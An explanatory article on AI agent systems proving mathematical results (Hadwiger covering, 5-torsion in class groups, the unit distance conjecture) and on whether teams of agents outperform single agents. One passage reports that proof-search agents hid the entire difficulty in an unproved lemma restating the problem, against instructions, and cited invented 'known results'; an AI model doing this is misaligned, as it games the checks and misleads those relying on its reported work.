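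Woodruff and Yasuda showed in 2025 that around k^(p/2)/εᵖ points are enough when p > 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓₚ Subspace Approximation* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) reduces this to k^(p/2)/ε². For p = 4 and an error of 10 percent, the number of points falls from 10,000k² to 100k².

For p > 2 the method of choosing points hasn't changed, only the analysis. The method repeatedly thins out the data, and for p = 4 it keeps a point with probability

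min(1, Nτ²/α).

Here N is the current number of points, α is roughly ε², and τ is a score for how much the point matters. The scores add up to at most 2k. The older analysis took the factor 1/α outside the minimum, which gave an estimate of about (k/α)√N points left after each round. The number of points stops shrinking when N = (k/α)√N, which gives N = k²/α², or roughly k²/ε⁴.

The new analysis keeps 1/α inside the minimum and uses the inequality min(1, y²) ≤ y for positive y. With y = τ√(N/α), about k√(N/α) points remain, and repeating the step settles the count at k²/α, or k²/ε². This elementary inequality removes a factor of 1/ε² when p = 4.

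The paper also improves the bound for p between 1 and 2, using a different and longer argument. It shows that this new bound is optimal up to logarithms unless k is very small. For p > 2, a gap remains between the upper bound and the best lower bound, which is k^(p/2)/ε + k/ε².

The result on embeddings comes from search. A search system can describe each document by up to m vectors and score it by the one that best matches the query, meaning the one with the largest inner product. Searching would be simpler with a single vector per document. Lin and colleagues summarise a proof that such a vector must sometimes be enormously long. For any fixed δ between 0 and 1 and large enough m, there are queries and documents for which scores accurate to within ε require at least

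m^(c/ε^(2 − 2δ))

coordinates, where c > 0 depends on δ. A known construction needs an exponent of order 1/ε², while the earlier lower bound had only 1/ε. For ε = 0.1 these are 100 and 10, ignoring constants, and the new bound comes close to the larger one. It concerns specially built worst cases, so shorter vectors may still work well on ordinary documents.

### Who chose, guided and checked

The papers on prefix matrices, sparse least squares and quantization credit their proofs to a "fully automated" system built on Gemini, and say the authors verified and edited them. The embedding result came about the same way. The abstract of the coreset paper doesn't mention AI, but Lin and colleagues credit Colosseum with the initial proof for p > 2. It is unclear who or what found the argument for smaller p.

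It is unclear from these accounts who chose the problems, but the authors were well placed to do so. David Woodruff, who co-wrote all five papers, had also co-written the 2025 coreset result. Rajesh Jayaram, who co-wrote the embedding paper, had proved the earlier lower bound. They knew which parts of their own theorems looked as if they could be improved, and they could state the question precisely.

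"Fully automated" suggests that nobody guided the agents once a run had started. The prompts, the number of attempts and the number of other problems on which the agents failed are not public, so we can't calculate a success rate from the five successes.

Experts checked the results by reading them, and Google's announcement mentions Lean only for Knuth's problem. Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff are specialists in this area, but they also helped build Colosseum.

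### The unit distance conjecture, offline

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles sharing a side. For large n, Erdős used a square grid. Twelve steps on a grid have length 5, such as (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, −3), so if the grid is shrunk by a factor of 5, most points have twelve others at distance 1, which makes about 6n pairs. There are 24 steps of length √325, so shrinking the grid by that factor instead gives about 12n pairs.

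Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c, by choosing ever better lengths. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen for any arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. A group of mathematicians including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers then simplified and verified the argument, which shows that for some fixed δ > 0, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exist for infinitely many n.

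Lin and colleagues then ran Colosseum on the same problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft, which is on GitHub. Between rounds, the agents kept a shared record of partial results, objections and failed approaches. The draft relies on "unramified towers", infinite sequences of number systems in which each extends the one before. Lin and colleagues say these towers are also the central structure of OpenAI's solution.

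The solution was almost certainly not in Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes agents that already ran on this model, and Google DeepMind published that work on 21 May, within days of the disproof. The model must therefore predate the published solution, unless Google later retrained it under the same name. It also ran offline, so it could not have retrieved the solution.

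For eighty years, mathematicians had to choose whether to try to prove the conjecture or refute it, but the people who set up Google's run already knew whether it was true. The wording of the task is especially important because Colosseum's standard instructions tell agents to keep trying to prove the stated target unless something has already refuted it. If the target was "find more than n^(1 + δ) pairs", the agents started in the right direction. The phrase "constructive lower bound" in the draft's title may reflect such a target, but the published account doesn't include the prompt.

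Lin and colleagues also describe the draft cautiously, as "pursuing" a bound of the right form with an explicit value for the extra exponent, and they don't report that anyone has verified it. The run is good evidence that an older public model, with enough attempts and a record of its failures, can find the main idea of a famous disproof, but weaker evidence that the model could have completed the proof or would have looked for a counterexample before anyone knew one existed.

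## Proofs from Google's other agent systems in the same weeks

Between 24 November and 3 December 2026, Google's researchers published nine more mathematics papers with proofs by AI agents. Google credits all nine to systems other than /teamwork. One paper proves the three-dimensional case of the Hadwiger covering conjecture. Six appeared together on 25 November, on subjects from factoring to game theory. The other two are about class groups, which measure how unique factorization fails in larger systems of numbers.

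| Result | System | Model | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems (August) | /teamwork according to Google, Stellar Colosseum according to its developers | Gemini 3.7 Flash or 3.1 Pro | Reported only for Knuth's problem |
| Weil conjectures (13 November) | Teamwork-LEAP | Several Gemini models | Reported, no public files known |
| Hadwiger covering theorem (24 November) | An experimental system with no public name | Gemini 4 Carbon | Public |
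| Six papers (25 November) | Cogentic | Gemini 4 | None reported |
| Two papers on class groups (2 and 3 December) | Cogentic, with help from Aletheia2 | An unreleased version of Gemini 4 | Reported, files promised |

### Covering a solid with eight smaller copies

A convex body is a solid without dents or holes, such as an egg, a brick or a pyramid. How many smaller copies of it are needed to cover the original, if the copies can be moved but not turned? A cube needs at least eight, because a smaller cube with the same orientation can contain only one of the original's corners.

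In 1957 Hugo Hadwiger asked whether eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body are enough to cover it, and whether 2ᵈ are enough in d dimensions. Friedrich Levi had already proved that four are enough in the plane. In three dimensions, Marek Lassak proved the bound of eight in 1984 for bodies symmetric about a center. For other bodies, the best bound was 16 in 1999 and 14 in 2023. *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions* (Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić, 2026) reduced it to eight.

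Mathematicians often prove something for simple shapes and then approximate all other shapes by simple ones, but that method fails here. A cube needs eight copies, while a cube with rounded edges and corners needs only four, however slight the rounding. As the rounding shrinks, the four copies have to be closer to full size, and in the limit they are no smaller than the original.

### Lighting the boundary

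The proof uses a restatement that Vladimir Boltyanski found in 1960. A direction "lights" a point on the boundary if a ray from that point in that direction enters the body's interior. The number of smaller copies needed to cover a body equals the number of directions needed to light its whole boundary.

Suppose the direction u lights the point x. If the body moves a short way in the opposite direction, x ends up in its interior, so the moved body can shrink a little and still contain x.

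For a cube with corners at (±1, ±1, ±1), a direction lights the corner (1, 1, 1) only if all three of its coordinates are negative. Each corner requires a different combination of signs, so the cube needs eight directions. 新智元's *Gemini 4 Carbon点亮8颗太阳！70年几何悬案告破，只用6页神级证明* (2026) explains the theorem with suns around a planet and states that one beam can light seven of a cube's corners. Under the paper's definition, a beam lights at most one corner, because a ray that only runs along a face doesn't count.

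When the body is viewed along a direction w, the boundary points on the edge of its silhouette form the shadow boundary. On a globe seen from above the North Pole, this is the equator. The line parallel to w through any other boundary point passes through the interior, so either w or −w lights that point. These two directions light everything except the shadow boundary, which leaves six directions for that curve.

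The shadow boundary isn't always a curve. If the body is a cylinder and w points along its axis, the shadow boundary is the entire curved side. The proof therefore uses only directions that are not parallel to any line segment on the body's surface. Günter Ewald, David Larman and Ambrose Rogers proved in 1970 that almost every direction qualifies.

### Why a curve shorter than 2 needs one direction

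The proof measures lengths relative to the body K. In each direction, the longest straight line that fits inside K has length 2. On this scale every edge of a cube has length 2, and so does every edge of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The formal definition uses the set

S = ½(K − K),

which consists of half the difference between every two points of K. S is symmetric even if K is not.

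The main lemma is that one direction can light any curve on the boundary that is shorter than 2. Take three points x₁, x₂ and x₃ along the curve. The step from x₁ to x₂ is parallel to some longest line in K, from u₁ to w₁, and the same holds for the next step:

x₂ − x₁ = a₁(w₁ − u₁) and x₃ − x₂ = a₂(w₂ − u₂).

Here a₁ and a₂ are half the lengths of the steps, so they add up to less than 1. Let v = x₁ − a₁u₁ − a₂u₂. Then

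- x₁ − v = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂
- x₂ − v = a₁w₁ + a₂u₂
- x₃ − v = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂

Each right-hand side combines points of K with weights that add up to less than 1. If the origin is inside K, all three combinations lie in a smaller copy of K. Shifting that copy by v gives a set that contains x₁, x₂ and x₃, so the direction −v lights all three points.

The same calculation works for any number of points, and a limiting argument extends it to the whole curve. An early version of the paper treated four points at a time and then used Helly's theorem, a classic result about when convex sets have a point in common. 郑 notes that the proof does not need this theorem.

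The lemma would fail for a curve of length exactly 2. An edge of a cube has that length, and its two ends need different directions.

### Why some shadow boundary is shorter than 12

The proof averages over all directions to find a direction w whose shadow boundary is shorter than 12. This boundary can be cut into six pieces, each shorter than 2. Six directions light the pieces, and w and −w light the rest, for a total of eight.

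Stretching a body doesn't change how many copies it needs, so the proof stretches K until the largest ellipsoid inside S is a ball of radius 1. Because S contains this ball, a length measured relative to K is never greater than the ordinary length.

Fritz John proved in 1948 that the ball then touches S at points v₁, v₂, ... with positive weights c₁, c₂, ... that add up to 3, such that every point x satisfies

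x = c₁⟨v₁, x⟩v₁ + c₂⟨v₂, x⟩v₂ + ...

Let h(u) be how far S extends from its center in the direction u. John's formula implies that

h(u) ≤ c₁|⟨v₁, u⟩| + c₂|⟨v₂, u⟩| + ...

For a fixed v of length 1, the average of |⟨v, u⟩| over all directions u is ½. The average of h is therefore at most 3/2. K has the same average, since averaging over opposite directions cancels its asymmetry.

If K is a polyhedron, its shadow boundary consists of edges. A formula of Augustin-Louis Cauchy gives the average perimeter of the flat shadow as 2π times the average of h. The edges look shorter in the shadow than they are, by a factor that averages π/4. The average length of the edges themselves is therefore

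2π × (average of h) ÷ (π/4) = 8 × (average of h) ≤ 12.

A cube reaches this limit. From almost every direction, its shadow boundary consists of six edges of length 2, totaling 12. For a tetrahedron, it consists of three or four edges, totaling 6 or 8. Aiger and colleagues show that only cubes and their stretched versions, called parallelepipeds, average exactly 12. Any other polyhedron has a lower average, so at least one direction gives a shadow boundary shorter than 12.

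For curved bodies, the proof encloses K in a series of polyhedra that fit more and more tightly. It uses them only to measure lengths and does not cover them, which avoids the problem with the rounded cube. The length of their shadow boundaries, averaged over viewing directions, eventually stays below 12 by a fixed margin. Fatou's lemma, a standard theorem, then gives a single direction from which infinitely many of these boundaries are shorter than 12 by nearly that margin. They approach the shadow boundary of K, which can be shorter than the limit of their lengths but not longer. For example, a fine zigzag around a globe can be much longer than the equator it approaches.

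Parallelepipeds are the only case left. Eight copies at two-thirds size, one in each corner, cover a parallelepiped, because along every edge one copy covers the first two-thirds and another covers the last two-thirds.

Almost all the ingredients are classical, as Aiger and colleagues point out, but the proof works with no slack in the numbers. It remains open whether parallelepipeds are the only bodies that need all eight copies. This method can't settle that question, because a slightly rounded cube can have an average shadow boundary arbitrarily close to 12.

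The method also fails in four dimensions, where the shadow boundary is a surface and cannot be divided by length. For large d, Gorodzha (2026), in *Fractional illumination and the optimal exponential rate in Hadwiger's covering conjecture*, proved a bound of

2ᵈ(d log d + d log log d + O(d)),

where O(d) stands for a term that grows no faster than d. This has the right exponential growth but is still larger than the conjectured 2ᵈ.

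### The Lean proof and the people behind it

The Lean proof, complete and without extra axioms, has 34 files and 13,725 lines, although one version of the paper gives 13,663. Aiger and colleagues print the formal statement in 18 lines, and 新智元 reports that it relies on Mathlib's own definitions of "compact", "convex" and "interior". A similar statement would be:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem hadwiger_three (K : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)))
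    (hcompact : IsCompact K) (hconvex : Convex ℝ K)
    (hsolid : (interior K).Nonempty) :
    ∃ r : ℝ, 0 < r ∧ r < 1 ∧
      ∃ v : Fin 8 → EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3),
        K ⊆ ⋃ i, (fun x => r • x + v i) '' K := by
  sorry
```

The last line means that eight copies of K, each shrunk by the factor `r` and moved by one of the vectors `v i`, cover K. A reader has no new definitions to examine, so this result is much easier to audit than the Weil conjectures.

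According to the paper, an "experimental harness" on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof "with minimal human steering" from Dror Aiger and Goran Žužić, both at Google. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. Another harness on the same model wrote the Lean version. Aiger, Žužić and Sariel Har-Peled of the University of Illinois then checked the mathematics. Lenz (2026) reports in *Googles KI Gemini beweist eine 69 Jahre alte Vermutung der Geometrie* that they also spent a lot of time making the machine's text understandable.

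Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Cracks a 69-Year-Old Geometry Puzzle*, notes that the paper doesn't disclose the computing budget, the number of failed attempts or exactly how much guidance the system received. "Minimal steering" could mean a few words of encouragement or a hint that changed the direction of the search.

### Six papers from Cogentic

Google Research and Google DeepMind built Cogentic together. The six papers of 25 November come to 274 pages. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, Google's notes describe the system as working from the original problem statements without any human mathematician. Google posted the papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with no official announcement. Their main theorems are:

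- Factoring with random choices: an algorithm that never gives a wrong answer factors whole numbers with a proven running time of the same general form as the number field sieve, the best practical method. The sieve's running time depends on unproved assumptions.
- Factoring without random choices: a deterministic algorithm has a proven running time that grows more slowly than exponentially, the first such guarantee without unproved assumptions.
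- Game theory: for any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a fast deterministic algorithm finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than 1/5 by switching. The previous limit was about 1/3.
- Discrete logarithms: a better proven time limit applies to this problem in certain finite number systems that cryptographers no longer use.
- Communication: the log-rank conjecture relates the number of bits that two people must exchange to the rank of a matrix. Cogentic slightly improved a bound that had been stuck at the square root of the rank for more than a decade.
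- Networks: Frank Harary conjectured in 1964 that the versions of a network with one link removed determine the original, apart from very small exceptions. Cogentic proved this for networks whose number of links is at least a certain constant times the number of points.

The factoring papers attracted the most attention because much of today's encryption depends on factoring being hard. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, considers the work a theoretical milestone and no threat to encryption. The proven running time for a number N has the form

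exp(c · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

and 杨 gives the constant c as 105 for the new randomized algorithm, compared with about 1.92 for the practical sieve. For the 2,048-bit numbers common in encryption, the new guarantee is worse than that of simply trying every possible divisor.

### The average 5-torsion in class groups

Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. This can fail in a quadratic field, which extends the fractions by a square root. With √−5, for example,

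6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of these four factors splits any further. The class group is a finite group that measures this failure. It has one element when factorization is unique, two for √−5 and five for √−47. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements that give the identity when multiplied together five times. For √−5 that is only the identity itself, so the 5-torsion has size 1. For √−47 it has size 5.

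Cohen and Lenstra predicted in 1984 that the average size is exactly 2 for imaginary quadratic fields, those that use the square root of a negative number. The survey *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics* (2026) explains that, because there are infinitely many such fields, the average runs over larger and larger finite collections of them. The identity always contributes 1 to the size, so the other elements would contribute 1 on average. A field that has any other elements has at least four, so at most about a quarter of the fields could have them.

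The prediction covers every odd prime. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved it for 3 in 1971, but nobody had proved it for 5. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) refers to the whole conjecture in its title, but the article correctly describes the result as one case.

Before Cogentic, mathematicians could not show that the average for 5 is finite. In 2000 Kannan Soundararajan proved that the total 5-torsion of all the fields up to size X is at most about X^(5/4). The number of such fields is roughly proportional to X, so his bound allows the average to grow without limit. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes how Cogentic first proved that the average grows no faster than a power of log X, then that it stays bounded, and finally that it is exactly 2.

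The proof begins by replacing one complicated relation with two simpler ones. If x⁵ = 1 and y = x², then

x² = y and y² = x⁻¹.

Each relation involves three factors, counting repetitions, instead of five. Manjul Bhargava had found a way to represent such relations by 2 × 2 × 2 cubes of whole numbers. Cogentic joined two of these cubes along a shared face, which turned the problem into counting points in a region of a seven-dimensional space. The region is irregular, so the number of points in it can differ considerably from its volume. Cogentic used ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in moving systems, to show that these differences cancel out.

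The human mathematician on the project was Carlo Pagano of Concordia University and Google DeepMind, whose doctoral supervisor was Lenstra. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes Pagano as steering the system. 新智元 reports that the team pushed Cogentic to go from a bound to the exact value, but that Pagano understood the central idea only after Cogentic had a complete proof. These accounts are compatible if people set the goals and the system found the method.

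Pagano then turned the idea into a general method for all odd primes and gave it back to the agents. Cogentic used it for a new proof of Davenport and Heilbronn's theorem and for a second paper, about 3-torsion. That paper bounds the average square of the 3-torsion's size, so the whole average can't come from a vanishing share of fields with enormous 3-torsion. A positive proportion of both real and imaginary quadratic fields therefore have a class group whose size is divisible by 3.

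Aletheia2, the successor to Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, helped Pagano understand Cogentic's long proofs and edit the papers. It also applied the method to the prime 7, where it reduced the bound on the total to about X^1.276. This bound still doesn't show that the average is bounded.

The two papers total 261 pages, and Cogentic formalized their main theorems in Lean using only the standard axioms. Number theorists could read the written proofs by 5 December, but Google had not yet published the Lean files, so outsiders could not rerun the computer check. Google promised in its notes to publish the files soon.

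### How these systems compare with /teamwork

Cogentic's organization resembles that of a /teamwork team. A coordinator sets out several approaches to the problem, independent provers explore them in parallel, and reviewers look for flaws in the drafts. The system records proven lemmas and dead ends in a permanent ledger, much as a /teamwork team keeps its progress in project files. If reviewers reject a draft, Cogentic can still keep a correct lemma from it after checking the lemma again.

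Cogentic also has rules that do not appear in descriptions of /teamwork. One group of reviewers examines each draft separately, and another compares all the drafts from the same round for shared mistakes. The comparison might catch an error that several copies of one model tend to make, although reviewers that run on the same model may miss it too. Cogentic's coordinator must not guess the answer or favor a particular approach, but /teamwork's Orchestrator chooses the milestones, which is hard to do in a long proof without some view of which approach will work.

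Much less is public about the system behind the Hadwiger proof. 郑 sees a direct technical connection with /teamwork's Long Proof pattern but gives no details, and the paper doesn't mention /teamwork. The two systems may share code, or Google's teams may have arrived at similar designs. It is also unclear whether LEAP contributed to the Lean proofs for Hadwiger's conjecture and for class groups.

People outside Google can run /teamwork, but neither Cogentic nor the Hadwiger system is a public product. A mathematician who runs /teamwork on a similar problem is therefore using a different system and, for the class groups, also a different model.

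## Whether a team of agents does better than a single one

When a team of agents proves a theorem, teamwork is only one possible reason it succeeded. The agents also run on a strong model, use far more computation than a single answer would, and can often use Lean to detect failed proofs. To isolate the team's contribution, researchers would have to test the same model on the same problems with the same budget, both with and without the team.

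They would need two versions without the team. One is a single agent that works for a long time and keeps notes. The other is a group of agents that never communicate, because repetition alone can achieve a lot. Suppose that one attempt costs $20 and has a 5 percent chance of success. Ten independent attempts cost $200, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A team that costs $200 and succeeds 40 percent of the time is then no better than ten agents working independently. Repeated attempts are easy to use when the proofs are in Lean, because Lean checks which one is valid, but for proofs in ordinary language a person or a model has to identify the valid one.

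The test also needs many problems, because even if each version attempted 100, a result of 40 successes against 50 could easily be due to chance. Google doesn't seem to have published a test like this for /teamwork, and a handful of famous theorems can't replace one.

### Equal budgets, but no proofs

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared teams of agents with single agents on other kinds of work. They first tested 180 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark across four benchmarks, and later expanded this to 260 across six. The six benchmarks cover web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line tasks. The teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

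The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents work separately and the system combines their results. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work, as in /teamwork. In a decentralized team, the agents talk to one another directly. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to one another directly.

The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8 percent, by centralized teams in financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time. This is a relative change, and would turn a score of 30 into about 54. In the planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Each move in that game limits the later ones, and an agent knows about its colleagues' moves only from their messages. Splitting a fixed budget also leaves each agent with less for reasoning.

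Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent scored above about 45 percent. They also found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it.

For open problems, these findings are moderately encouraging. A single agent solves very few of them, so a team has plenty of room to improve on that, and /teamwork has the kind of central checking that limited the spread of errors. But a proof can resemble the planning game as much as the financial analysis, and none of the benchmarks required proofs. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their data explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87 percent of the configurations set aside for testing.

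The leaderboard of TeamBench, a benchmark with 851 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and incident response, is more mixed still. It compares a model working alone with a team of planner, executor and verifier:

| Model | Alone | Full team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 28.9 |

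The weakest model gained the most from working in a team, but GPT-5.4 Mini scored lower. A badly designed team can also do worse than a single agent, as the Gemini team did when it scored 16.7 without its planner.

### Four kinds of agent on nine Erdős problems

For proofs in Lean, the closest thing to a fair comparison comes from Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. At Google DeepMind they ran the most elaborate version of their system, AlphaProof Nexus, on 353 open Erdős problems. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. They then tried four versions of the system on those nine:

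- Basic: each agent works alone on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It edits a Lean file, reads the errors and tries again. At the end of a session it leaves a comment in the file about what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.
- Basic with AlphaProof: the agent can also send individual lemmas to AlphaProof, a model that Google DeepMind trained specifically to write Lean proofs.
- Evolutionary: ten agents share a database of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these proofs, and the rankings become scores like those of chess players, which guide the agents' choice of what to continue.
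- Full: the evolutionary version with AlphaProof.

The basic agent solved all nine problems. The full version, which adds coordination, was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, numbers 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others for the same success.

Number 125 is an example of what counts as "difficult" here. It concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, ...) and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, ...). The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. They do not, because powers of 3 and powers of 4 sometimes nearly coincide, as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 do. The largest number of the first kind below 243 is 121, and the largest of the second kind is 85. A sum below 243 can be at most 206, so every number from 207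 to 242 is missing. Such near-coincidences recur forever, and the proof uses them to thin out the sums repeatedly, so that their share gets as close to zero as one likes at some points in the count.

In one run, the agent's first draft put this whole idea into a single lemma, which AlphaProof could not prove. The agent then split it into two lemmas, one stating that suitable powers exist and the other that they produce a gap. The original claim follows from these two, and AlphaProof proved all of them. A single agent did this, so breaking a proof into lemmas doesn't require a team.

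The comparison covers only nine problems, all of which the full version had already solved. This favors the full version, because it leaves out any problem that only the basic agent could have solved. The basic agent also had 100 independent attempts at each problem, so the study tests whether communication between agents helps, not whether one attempt is enough.

The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organized. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic loop on two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and neither solved any problems. AlphaProof alone also solved none. Lean was available in all these runs, so a checker helps little if the model never produces a correct proof.

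Rating agents can rank badly flawed proofs highest. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated unfinished proofs from a sample of unsolved problems. Many had moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the agents were told not to do this. Others relied on "known results" that the model had made up.

### Written proofs and the 71 percent score

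Critics matter more when Lean does not check the proof. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026), spelled "TCSBench" in Google's August post, tests systems on this kind of proof. It uses 300 statements from papers at STOC, FOCS and SODA, the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. A system receives the definitions and earlier results it needs, in at most 10,000 tokens, and must write the missing proof without internet access.

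The benchmark can make the same theorem harder to prove by hiding steps. Suppose a theorem follows from lemma C, which follows from lemmas A and B. In the easy version the system may use C, while in a harder one it is given only A and B and has to find C itself.

The grader is Gemini 3.1 Flash, which also sees the published proof. It judges each answer four times, and an answer passes only if the grader approves it at least three times. On 100 proofs that experts had marked, it agreed with them more than 90 percent of the time. This is accurate enough to detect large differences, but not a gap of a few points.

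| System | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% |
| Opus 5 | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 52% |
| Colosseum, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% |
| Colosseum, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68% |
| Colosseum, choosing between its two proofs | 71.0% |

Colosseum, the forerunner of /teamwork's Long Proof pattern, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30.3 to 54 percent on the same problems. But it must have used much more computation than a single answer does, because it usually writes 16 candidates for each task. Paparas and colleagues don't state how much it used.

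The result for Deep Think, a slower mode of Gemini that explores many ideas before it answers, makes the importance of computation clearer. Without Colosseum, it reached 52 percent, six problems out of 300 short of Colosseum's 54 percent. Opus 5 used up its allowance of 128,000 tokens on 162 problems before it could answer. It was right on about 71 percent of the other 138, although these were probably easier.

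In August Google credited a score of 71 percent to its agent teams with Gemini 3.7 Flash. This is almost certainly the result in the last row, which also used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the model inside Colosseum from 3.1 Pro to 3.7 Flash added only one point. The other 16 points came from running the whole system once on each model and choosing the better proof.

To choose between two models' proofs, Colosseum has one model write eight critiques of the other's proof. If the critic judges the proof correct in more than half of them, Colosseum submits that proof. Otherwise, it submits the critic's own proof. At least one of the two proofs was correct for 217 problems, and this rule chose a correct one for 213 of them.

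A model is much worse at judging its own work than another model's. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its critiques were unanimous 93.4 percent of the time, so taking a vote among them adds little information. When the other model wrote the critiques, a correct proof scored better than an incorrect one in 85 to 90 percent of comparisons. A team whose Workers and Critics all run on one model, like the 93 agents that built Google's operating system in May, therefore has no critic from a different model, which may be the most useful kind.

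Part of the gain must come just from having two attempts. Each model solved more than 50 problems that the other missed, but two runs of the same model would also have solved somewhat different problems. Paparas and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also don't give a score for Gemini 3.7 Flash without Colosseum, so readers can't tell how much the team added to the model Google was advertising.

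Despite its name, *TCSAlgBench* is a different benchmark, with 398 problems. The paper *TCSAlgBench* (2026) describes better models and workflows as complementary, which fits these numbers.

### The AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician raised another score by a similar amount. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace in which a mathematician agrees on a research question with a coordinating agent. That agent starts several workstreams, such as a literature search, a computation and a proof, each with its own coordinator and specialized helpers. The agents share files and keep a permanent record of failed approaches, and the mathematician can step in at any time.

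FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48 percent), while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 19 percent. Epoch AI ran the test blind, so Google's researchers could not adjust the system to the problems.

This is strong evidence that the whole system is better than one run of its base model, but it doesn't show why. The co-mathematician used more computation, and it can search the literature and run programs on many machines at once. Some of its helpers can also call Deep Think, which scored far higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on TCS-Bench even without a team. A fair test would give a single agent Deep Think, the same tools and the same amount of computation.

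Zheng and colleagues designed the system to help mathematicians refine their questions. The benchmark also doesn't test this, because its problems are fixed and each has one right answer.

### Successive steps or parallel agents

Google's experience with /boost, the lighter alternative to /teamwork, suggests that adding agents does not always help. Cornelißen reports that Google examined its past runs and found that, on tightly connected code, successive rounds of writing and revising worked better than dividing the task among parallel agents. Cornelißen's report gives no figures for the difference.

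Lean proofs are in one respect easier to divide among agents than code. Later theorems use only a lemma's statement, so an agent can rewrite the lemma's proof without affecting anything else. Once the statements are fixed, many agents can work on different lemmas at the same time. In a program, by contrast, a new version of a function may be slower or treat an unusual input differently, and other parts may depend on the old behavior.

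But the statements and definitions are tightly connected. If an agent adds a condition to a lemma, every proof that uses the lemma must show that the condition holds. If it changes a definition, hundreds of finished proofs may stop working. The /boost finding probably does apply to this part of the work.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalizes long proofs with many agents. For a paper on an Erdős–Graham problem, the system used 58 workers over 19 rounds to prove four theorems. The plan needed 16 corrections over seven rounds. Eight of them, with at least one in every round, concerned a single estimate at the core of the argument. One estimate in the plan was false, since it implied that 1 ≤ 0 in an extreme case. More workers would not have helped much while the statement they had to prove was wrong.

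There is also some evidence from single proofs. In Kung and colleagues' ablations, Gemini solved more problems by repeatedly revising one attempt than by making many independent attempts. Claude's search for Knuth's cycles was also sequential, and its last exploration built on the one before. Neither case compares revision with a team that divides the work, so the /boost finding still needs a direct test on proofs.

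A reasonable design would have a few agents work out the plan step by step, then bring in the rest once the statements stop changing. Colosseum already works roughly this way, since its agents divide a proof into sections only after a strategy has passed a check.

### Will better models make teams unnecessary?

The best argument for teams on long proofs is speed. Suppose a formalization has 100 lemmas that take an hour each, and the longest chain of dependent lemmas has 20. A single agent needs 100 hours, while a large enough team needs about 20, even if it costs just as much. For a formalization with thousands of lemmas, a single agent might take years. In *LeanMarathon*, the largest run used 111 workers and 71 hours of agent time, for about $624.

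A long run doesn't by itself require a team, because Tsoukalas and colleagues' basic agent can use its notes to continue through many sessions, much as one Orchestrator hands over to the next. Having fresh critics check the work is a better reason to use several agents, especially if the critics run on different models.

Simple systems, however, have improved quickly. When Tsoukalas and colleagues planned their experiments, simple loops did poorly on competition problems, so they chose the full version of their agent. When they later compared the basic and full versions, the basic agent could solve every problem the full one had solved. They attribute this to better models and to feedback from Lean, and they think the full version's remaining advantage on hard problems may shrink as models improve.

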